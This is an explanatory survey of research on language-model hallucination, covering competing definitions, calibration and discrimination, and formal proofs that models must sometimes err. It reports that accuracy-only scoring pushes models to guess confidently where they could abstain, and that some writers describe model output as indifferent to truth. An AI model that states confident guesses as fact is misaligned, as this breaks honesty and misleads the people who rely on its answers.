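# Should factual error in language models be eliminated or managed? The answer for different kinds of system

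## What counts as a hallucination, and how models come to produce one

A large language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarize documents and draft reports. Some of what the models write is false, and these false statements, usually called hallucinations, tend to sound as fluent and confident as the true ones.

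OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a typical case. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, they got three wrong dates.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such errors. Some regard them as a defect that better training and scoring can remove. Others see them as a lasting property of these systems that developers should contain and disclose, and might even use in a few settings. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and partly because they often define hallucination differently. A goal that is achievable under one definition can be impossible under another.

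### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in huge amounts of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The text provides examples of fluent language, but nobody labels its statements as true or false. This is enough for the model to learn spelling and when to close brackets, which follow regular patterns that become clearer with more text, but not to learn an arbitrary fact that appears only once or twice. OpenAI compares the problem to image recognition. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from enough labelled photographs, but no program could learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, because birthdays are effectively random. A language model asked for an obscure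 person's birthday is in much the same position, except that it can always produce something in the form of a date.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the explainer, reduces hallucination to a classification problem. If the training data gives a system no way to tell incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure will lead it to generate some of the incorrect ones.

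Post-training, the second stage, turns the word predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. This stage could in principle teach the model to abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it does not do so reliably because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A blind guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point and an abstention has none, so a developer who wants high scores ends up with a model that guesses.

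The information available to a model when it answers also matters. The model may answer from memory, using only what training has stored in its parameters, or it may be part of a retrieval-grounded system, which fetches documents or receives them from the user and is designed to base its answer on them. A supplied document adds a second standard of correctness. Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world, and a false statement is a factual error regardless of what the model was given. Faithfulness is a statement's agreement with the source text. When the source is wrong or out of date, a statement can be faithful to it and still be a factual error.

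A model also has something like a degree of confidence, which one can estimate by asking the same question many times. If the answers keep agreeing, the model is confident in a statistical sense. The chatbot that produced three dissertation titles was not confident in this sense, but its wording didn't show that. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish two properties of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy on average, so a calibrated model is right on 60% of the answers to which it attaches 60% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

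### Removing the errors or living with them

Kalai and colleagues favour elimination. They argue that hallucinations are not mysterious and that the remedy is to change how the main tests are scored, so that a confident error is penalised more than an admission of uncertainty. OpenAI calls it a common misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. It thinks wrong answers can be removed, though the ignorance behind them may remain. Accuracy will still stay below 100% at any size of model, because some questions have no available answer.

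Yona and colleagues accept that a model can reach zero errors by refusing every question on which it is not certain, but they object that this discards too many correct answers. In a simulation whose confidence scores separated correct answers from wrong ones about as well as those measured in real models, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They would rather have the model give its uncertain answers and mark them as uncertain. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) goes further, starting from proofs that hallucination is inherent in language models and proposing to pick out the useful hallucinations and exploit them.

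Both camps accept that a model that never answers makes no false statements, and neither expects a model to know everything. They disagree about how many good answers are worth losing to avoid false ones, and about whether every false statement counts as a hallucination.

### The source document as the standard

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects more than 140 published uses of the term. In some it covers bias or incoherent replies, in others false information, and in at least one it means output unfaithful to the training data. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

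A single example helps in comparing the main definitions. A user gives a model a company's report from 2023, which lists Ruiz as chief executive, and asks who runs the company. Lee replaced Ruiz in 2025, and the user is asking after that. Consider four things the model might write:

- "Ruiz is chief executive." This agrees with the report and is now false.
- "Lee is chief executive." This is true and disagrees with the report.
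- "Ruiz spent ten years at a shipping firm." The report is silent about it, and it never happened.
- "I'm not sure, but it may be Okafor." Okafor never held the job, and the report does not mention the name.

The older definitions come from work on summaries, where there is always a source document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a summary hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the source document does not support, even if those words are true. A hallucination is intrinsic if it rearranges what is in the document into something the document does not support, and extrinsic if it adds material from outside. The paper's example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions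 Khan but does not describe him as a former mayor. Another wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the article mentions no Nigel. A third added the year of the election, 2016, which was correct but still extrinsic because it was not in the article.

Maynez and colleagues call that last kind a "factual hallucination", and the journalist's own summary contained the same addition. They defended additions that improved a summary and kept it factual, noting that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. In their own evaluation, though, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. They tested summarisers from 2020, so the figure should not be applied to current models. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey that uses the same division, states that extrinsic material is often accurate.

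In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) apply the division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination to translation, dialogue and other tasks, but change it slightly. For them, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. Their general definition, text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", is very wide. It covers a model that reproduces somebody's real email address from its training text, because the address is not in the source. They also observe that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summaries and higher in open conversation, where a partner who only repeats the source would be dull.

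Under both definitions, "Lee is chief executive" is a hallucination and "Ruiz is chief executive" is not, but the definitions differ on which type of hallucination the Lee answer is. Under the 2020 definition it is extrinsic, because the name is new material, like "Nigel". Under the 2022 definition it is intrinsic, because it contradicts the report. But if the report is read as stating only who held the post in 2023, a sentence about the present does not contradict it.

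In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), the computational linguist Kees van Deemter similarly complained that the classifications researchers use for text generated from data are unclear, and he proposed rebuilding them on logic. A logical approach is attractive here because one must settle which date each sentence is about before deciding whether "Lee is chief executive" follows from the report, conflicts with it or does neither.

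### The world and the training data as standards

Most questions to a chatbot come without a document, so defining hallucination as "unfaithful to the source" requires something else to serve as the source. Ji and colleagues had already noticed that researchers were using world knowledge for this purpose in question answering. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) formalized the broader definition. It distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which diverge from real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or contradict themselves.

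This means that both direct answers to the user with the old report are hallucinations. "Ruiz is chief executive" is a factuality hallucination, and "Lee is chief executive" is a faithfulness hallucination. The model can still write "The 2023 report lists Ruiz as chief executive", which is both true and faithful, but the user doesn't learn who is chief executive now.

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", without reference to a source. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from a lecture that Kalai gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doesn't require plausibility either and counts any false information that a model outputs. Under both definitions, the Ruiz answer is a hallucination and the Lee answer is not, the reverse of how summarisation research classifies them. The two definitions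 may differ on the hedged guess about Okafor. The lecture notes' definition covers it if a guess counts as information, but OpenAI's explainer also describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates" an untrue answer, which would exclude a hedged guess. However, the explainer's scheme for scoring tests has only three categories (accurate, error, abstention) and reserves abstention for responses that do not hazard a guess, so the Okafor answer would be scored as an error.

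In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to the trend toward judging hallucination against real-world facts. Three of them, Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung, had also worked on the 2022 survey. The group wants to reserve "hallucination" for output inconsistent with the input (intrinsic) or with the training data (extrinsic), and to treat disagreement with the world as a separate problem, factuality. In one of their examples, a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, because the Paris games have taken place, but it isn't a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another, a document places the most recent games in Cape Town, and the user asks where they were held according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as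 a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

The argument for separating hallucination from factuality is practical. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which people may dispute, whereas hallucination is judged against the input and the training data, which are fixed. The remedies also differ, since refusing to answer prevents hallucination without adding knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge. But outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so the benchmark has to use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Bang and colleagues also do not count output as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it, so a popular myth would not count. This definition helps a developer find out which component failed, but it does not help a member of the public who repeats the myth.

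### A reference world that the evaluator declares

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fit all of these into one scheme. They define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, where the error is visible in the output, and they require whoever runs an evaluation to declare which world. Take an input $x$ and an output $y$, and break $y$ into its separate claims, $C(y)$. The evaluator specifies a reference world $W$, which might be a document, a database or the state of a chess game. There is also a view, the part of $W$ that the model can see, and a conflict policy $P$, a rule for which source wins when two disagree. Together these give a truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ that marks each claim $c$ as true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if

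$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

If the evaluator treats the 2023 report as the only reference, "Ruiz is chief executive" is true and "Lee is chief executive" is false. The claim about ten years at a shipping firm is unknown, so it is not a hallucination unless the evaluator also rules that the report is complete and that anything missing from it is false. If the reference is instead the current state of the world, the Lee answer is true, and the Ruiz answer and the shipping firm claim are both false. For open questions, Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded reference such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. With a copy from 2024, the Ruiz answer would be true again.

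The scheme does not settle which of these references is right for the user with the report, and its makers do not claim it does. It is useful because it makes explicit a choice that other evaluations leave unstated. When a company announces that it has cut hallucinations by 40%, readers can ask which reference it used to count them.

The formal definition doesn't cover a hedged guess like "X is likely true" unless the model attaches something checkable, such as a probability of 70%. A more serious problem is that the definition can't exclude errors of incentive, where a model is uncertain but its training has pushed it into a confident answer. Liu and colleagues want to exclude these errors, but the definition depends only on whether the output contains a false claim, and a false claim that comes from bad incentives reads exactly like one that comes from a wrong picture of the world. The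 exclusion would also remove many of the cases that other researchers most want to discuss, since incentives are a large part of how Kalai's group explains hallucination.

### Confidence as part of the definition

Yona and colleagues add the condition that an error is a hallucination only if it is "delivered without appropriate qualification". Their subject is answering from memory, so applying the definition to a supplied report stretches it a little. Under it, "Ruiz is chief executive" and the shipping firm are hallucinations, while the hedged guess about Okafor is a hypothesis for the user to consider. The hedge must also show faithful uncertainty, meaning that the doubt it expresses matches the model's internal uncertainty about that particular answer. ("Faithful" here means faithful to the model's internal state, not to a document.) If the model would have named Okafor every time, "I'm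 not sure" misreports its state.

Kim and colleagues also restrict the term to confident errors, which they divide into two kinds by asking the question again with different wording, instructions or sampling settings, but no added hints. If any version produces the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. If none does, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably needs new information. Only about ten rewordings are needed for fairly stable labels, which help a developer decide whether to work on prompts or on knowledge.

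Their formal rules do not quite match their verbal definition, because the rules label questions, not sentences. Suppose the model first gives the hedged guess about Okafor, then answers "Lee" when the question is reworded. The rules classify this as a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination, even though the first reply was openly uncertain. Or suppose the model first answers "Ruiz" without hedging, no rewording produces the correct answer, and one produces "I don't know". The rules classify that question as expressed uncertainty, so the unhedged falsehood is not counted as a hallucination. This second case could realistically occur, since one version of their test adds an instruction inviting the model to admit uncertainty.

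The table gives the verdicts on all four outputs, taking each definition in its plain wording. "Yes" means that the output is a hallucination.

| Definition | "Ruiz is chief executive" | "Lee is chief executive" | Ten years at a shipping firm | "Not sure, may be Okafor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported by the document (Maynez and colleagues) | No | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic |
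| Contradicts the source or cannot be verified from it (Ji and colleagues) | No | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic |
| Departs from the facts or from the context (Huang et al.) | Yes, factuality | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, factuality | Yes, both |
| Inconsistent with input or training data (Bang and colleagues) | No, a factuality failure | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic |
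| Plausible falsehood (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| False in a declared world, here the report (Liu and colleagues) | No | Yes | No, unknown | Outside the definition |
| False in a declared world, here the present day (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Outside the definition |
| Confident error (Yona and colleagues; Kim and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### Objections to the word itself

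Some critics would drop the term "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a vivid perception with no external stimulus, and a language model that gets a dissertation title wrong has not perceived anything. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on how reliable users find these systems, traces how the term was borrowed and the dispute over its use. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) adds that the models have no consciousness or subjective experience for the metaphor to describe. It discusses "confabulation" as a replacement, after the disorder in which patients produce false memories without intending to deceive. Confabulation is closer to what happens when a model fills a gap, but the clinical term is narrower because it implies missing or inaccessible knowledge, which is why Kim and colleagues use it for only one subtype.

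The legal-practice paper *Caveat Lector* (2024) reports a different worry, that the word suggests output that looks implausible or nonsensical, when the trouble with these errors is that they look plausible. The paper acknowledges that the term has stuck. Ji and colleagues found that its first technical use was in computer vision, where it meant something desirable, such as filling in detail to sharpen a blurred image.

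A more radical objection draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which defines bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). As *Machine Bullshit* (2025) explains, they distinguished "hard" bullshit, which misleads the audience about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which is indifference with no hidden agenda. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) takes the same line, arguing that because a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, "hallucination" is only a judgment people make afterwards, and nothing meaningful separates one output from another.

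On this view, "Lee is chief executive" is no better than the invented years at the shipping firm, because both came from a process indifferent to truth, even though one happens to be right. This has some force as a warning to users, since fluency is no evidence of truth, but it is too strong as a claim about how models work. Yona and colleagues reviewed published measurements of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. So something inside the model does distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though imperfectly. Even *Machine Bullshit* introduces an index of indifference to truth and finds higher indifference in models after post-training on human ratings. If training can raise the index, indifference is a matter of degree, and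 other training might lower it.

### What each definition implies for elimination

If hallucination means departure from a source, copying eliminates it. A system that returns only sentences from the 2023 report will never write anything the report fails to support, though it will keep naming Ruiz to every user who asks. Such a system would be of little use for most purposes, but it shows that this definition allows a hallucination rate of zero. The definition in *HalluLens* is nearly as favourable to elimination, because answers are judged against material the model has already received, and a model can refuse questions that go beyond it. Under both definitions, out-of-date answers remain but are classified as something other than hallucinations.

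If hallucination means a false statement about the world, a model can eliminate it by abstaining, which is the basis for OpenAI's denial that hallucinations are inevitable. This denial and the theorem in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) can both be right, because the theorem concerns a system that has to use its knowledge, while OpenAI is talking about one that can abstain. The paper's definition of hallucination covers output that is incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported by the training data. In its opening example, about the outcome of diplomatic talks, the paper grants that a model can avoid hallucination by professing uncertainty about everything, but rejects this solution because the model would be denying knowledge it has.

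If a hallucination is defined as a confident error, a model could avoid hallucinating by hedging every sentence. Yona and colleagues rule this out by requiring hedges to track the model's real uncertainty, since readers can't tell from uniform hedging which claims are doubtful. Even then, a model can be thoroughly confident and wrong, as it might well be about Ruiz, and honest wording does not help with that. They call these hallucinations "honest mistakes" and expect only further knowledge to reduce them.

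Eliminating hallucination would also defeat the purpose of some tasks. Maynez and colleagues remarked in passing that open-ended generation, meaning free-form writing such as a story with no fixed source and no single right continuation, "requires the model to hallucinate text". That is correct in their sense of the word, because a short story consists entirely of unsupported material, but nobody would call it a factual error.

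Whichever definition in the table we use, the four sentences about the company stay the same, and a user who writes to Ruiz because of the first one has written to the wrong person. The definitions also don't measure how much a mistake matters. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter makes this point against yes-or-no labels with the example of a system that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. If it wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get inappropriate care. The same mistake about the patient's wife would probably have no effect, but each counts as one error under a yes-or-no label.

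## Proofs that a language model must sometimes be wrong

Several groups have published proofs that language models must hallucinate, and other writers cite them as a reason to stop trying to eliminate the errors. The proofs make quite different assumptions. Some use the theory of computation to show that any program gives wrong answers in at least one possible world. Others use statistics to estimate how often a model should state falsehoods right after pretraining. OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are not inevitable is compatible with nearly all of these proofs, because people use "inevitable" in more than one sense.

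### A truth built to contradict every model

Truth in the real world is hard to define, so Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, work in a formal world where every question $s$ has exactly one correct answer, $f(s)$. The function $f$ is the ground truth. A language model is any program that always finishes and returns an answer. Training changes the program, so the model after ten training examples and the model after eleven count as separate states. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if every one of its states gets at least one question wrong.

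The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models. Every current language model runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, and a program can list all models of that kind. The list includes every training state of every model. A second list contains all possible questions, which can be listed because each is a finite string of characters. A table then records each model's answer to each question. Here is an invented corner of such a table, for questions whose answers are numbers.

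| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model B | 4 | **1** | 2 | 5 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| Model D | 4 | 7 | 2 | **8** |
| Ground truth, first version | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Ground truth, second version | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

The proof builds the ground truth from the diagonal, shown in bold. It sets the correct answer to question 1 to something other than model A's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to something other than model B's, and so on. The first version does this by adding one to each answer on the diagonal. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

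That guarantees only one error per model. Model A, for example, is right about question 4. So for their second theorem, Xu and colleagues choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models from the top of the column down to the diagonal. In the table, the correct answer is one more than the largest of those answers. Model A is now wrong about every question, B about every question from the second on, and C from the third on. Every model in the infinite list is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions.

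A third theorem applies the construction to any single computable model by treating it as a list of one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen this to one ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often, although their main result points the other way. (No program could compute such a truth, since that program would itself be a model that never errs.)

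For every computable model, there is some ground truth on which it errs infinitely often, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. The proof starts with the models and constructs a ground truth from their answers, so it does not show that the truth about birthdays or chief executives is of this kind. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real systems because they consider the formal world part of the real one, but a model that fails in a constructed world will not necessarily fail in ours. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that any model can give wrong answers in an adversarial world and that not every such error should be called a hallucination. It argues instead that hallucination is inevitable because the world is open.

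Xu and colleagues do name some problems that were not constructed to make a model fail. A request for every string of length $n$ in a two-letter alphabet has $2^n$ strings as its answer, and a polynomial-time model cannot list them all once $n$ is large enough. No program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. These limits are real, but they concern questions that are much harder to compute than someone's birthday is to look up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not explain errors on problems a model can compute, which include the invented birthdays and dissertation titles. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about single models does not apply to one that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine or a database.

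### Undecidable questions and competing components

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) relies on undecidable problems. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to show that a model must make infinitely many errors about halting. If it made only finitely many, a program could store the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest, which would contradict Turing's proof. This argument is stronger than the diagonal construction in one respect, because its ground truth is a natural one, but it requires the model to answer yes or no every time.

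Michal Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge, competing to shape the answer. Karpowicz proves that when the parts compete over a fact they hold in common, no way of combining them meets four conditions at once: the parts report what they know truthfully, the answer carries no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows. This impossibility does not arise where the parts don't compete. The theorem is about excess confidence, and Karpowicz states that an overconfident answer may still be true and that the result does not make error inevitable for every model or every query.

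### How often a pretrained model should err

Banerjee and colleagues also argue that every stage, from compiling the training data to generating the text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. But a non-zero probability can be one in ten or one in a trillion. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observe that a model that gives every string of words some tiny probability will trivially hallucinate with some tiny probability. They set out to bound the rate of hallucination, since that is what matters.

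Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model can learn this only if it appears in the training text, preferably several times. But a model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 and apply it to numbers that weren't in its training text, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts like this one.

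The setting is generous to the model. The training text contains no falsehoods and the world doesn't change. Even so, new statements of an arbitrary kind keep turning up in text (who had what for lunch, and where), so a good predictor has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and it cannot tell which of those are true. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99% over the training data,

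$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by $n$. Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities for statements and the frequencies of those statements in real text. The last two terms are small when false statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones and the training set is large. The bound also requires that all unseen statements have, on average, the same chance of being true.

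If half of all posts about lunch report something that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Books and articles, by contrast, appear in reference lists, catalogues and their authors' CVs, so few are mentioned only once, and the bound gives no reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these must have some other cause, such as the model's limited capacity, and that a different architecture or learning algorithm might reduce them.

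### Generating valid text is harder than recognising it

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to all kinds of error, and to models that receive prompts and may abstain. It is the *Nature* version of the 2025 work behind OpenAI's explainer. Its main step is a reduction. Any model that generates text can also be used to classify texts as valid or invalid, so if that classification is hard, the model must also make errors when it generates text. The simplest version, without prompts, uses the following symbols.

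- $E$ is the set of plausible texts that contain an error and $V$ the set of plausible texts that are valid, with $|E|$ and $|V|$ their sizes. "I don't know" belongs to $V$.
- $p$ is the probability distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and $\hat p$ is the distribution that the pretrained model has learned.
- $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(E)$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
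- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the error rate on the "is it valid?" test. Half of the test texts come from $p$, and the other half come from $E$, uniformly at random. The model counts as judging a text $x$ valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, and as judging it an error otherwise.
- $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts with $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. It compares how often the model writes the texts it rates as probable with how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

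The theorem is that for any model,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The proof has two cases, one for each way of failing the test. In the first, the model classifies a false text as valid. That text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the test errors. In the second, the model gives valid texts too little probability. By the definition of $\delta$, the model puts almost as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for only a little of that probability, at most $1/|E|$ each and $|V|/|E|$ in all, so the rest must fall on errors.

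In the version with prompts, a question about a person's birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model fails the validity test 10% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.01, it must generate errors at least 18% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why $\delta$ should be small after pretraining. If we multiply the probabilities of all the texts in $T$ by a common factor and then rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the training loss changes at a rate equal in size to $\delta$. If $\delta$ were not near zero, this simple adjustment would improve the model's predictions, and a training procedure able to approximate it would already have made it.

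The reduction also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, the standard kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same words beginning with "He", so if the two sentences are equally common, it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. A better model can fix this kind of error. OpenAI's 2025 paper gives a more recent example, in which DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counted letters reliably.

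### Facts that the training text mentions once

A better model doesn't help with birthdays that are missing from the training text. How much this matters depends on how often users ask about those birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate this frequency with a method due to Turing.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that person's birthday. The next mention in new text should therefore have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. A calibrated model writes about such people as often as real text does, but it can only guess their birthdays, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. So roughly 20% of its birthday statements should be false.

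In the formal version, $N$ is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of prompts answered exactly once in them, divided by $N$. With $E_c$ for the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$, any learning algorithm satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The 1,000 mentions above only illustrate the ratio. At $N = 1{,}000$ the third term is about 2.4, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. With the same ratio in 100 million mentions, the third term is about 0.015, and the bound is about 18% when $\delta$ is zero.

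The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that the trained model cannot depend on answers that were absent from its training data. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training, so whatever the model has learned, its judgments about them are no better than coin flips. The supplement also shows that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the bound. An efficient algorithm can memorise every birthday it has seen. For everyone else, it can abstain as often as the training text does and otherwise pick a date at random. Its error rate is at most about $\mathrm{sr}$.

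When every fact of a given type appears many times in the training data, the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is zero, so the bound allows a model to make no errors on those facts. Country capitals are an example, and models rarely get them wrong. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran controlled experiments on how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related. Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely agree with the theory.

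The share of facts that are singletons in a real training set is harder to estimate. Developers raise it by removing duplicates. Kalai and Vempala add that in many data collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once even as the collection grows. If this is true of facts on the web, a larger crawl adds new singletons about as fast as it turns old ones into repeated facts.

### Why the bound does not cover models that abstain

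A model that gives the birthdays it has seen and writes "I don't know" for everyone else makes no errors. But in the 20% of cases that concern new people, the training text gives a date and this model never does, so $\delta$ is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate. The theorem still holds for the model, but its lower bound is no longer above zero.

Post-training can produce such a model, but pretraining will not, because it rewards predicting what the text contains, and an obituary contains a date. OpenAI's 2025 paper therefore describes hallucinations as "inevitable only for base models", meaning models straight from pretraining, and the *Nature* version adds that finished models should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means the match between the probability a model gives a text and that text's frequency in the training distribution. A model that abstains can still be calibrated in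 the everyday sense, with confidence that matches its accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that post-training works this way. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala cite this as consistent with their account, but caution that the tests used multiple-choice questions and so measured a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

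A model cannot avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as any probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not, and that more training data cannot eliminate the errors while it continues to innovate. To avoid them, the model has to stop giving probability to statements outside its training data, such as invented dates.

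The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can write a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data. The framework also has no independent notion of truth, so if the training data is a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason that a model must make mistakes about a document the user supplies, since a system that can check its output against the document can filter them out.

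### Avoiding invalid output and keeping breadth

The safest model would write only "I am a language model". *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses this example to introduce a second requirement, breadth, which is the ability to produce the full range of valid output. The paper builds on work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in which an adversary picks a target language from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals valid strings from it one at a time. A language here is an infinite set of strings, which one can think of as the true statements. The algorithm must produce new strings from the target without being told whether its own attempts are valid.

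Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidates. After finitely many examples, everything it produces is valid. This was surprising because classical results show that identifying the target language is impossible for most lists. However, to stay valid, their algorithm covers less and less of the target as it sees more examples.

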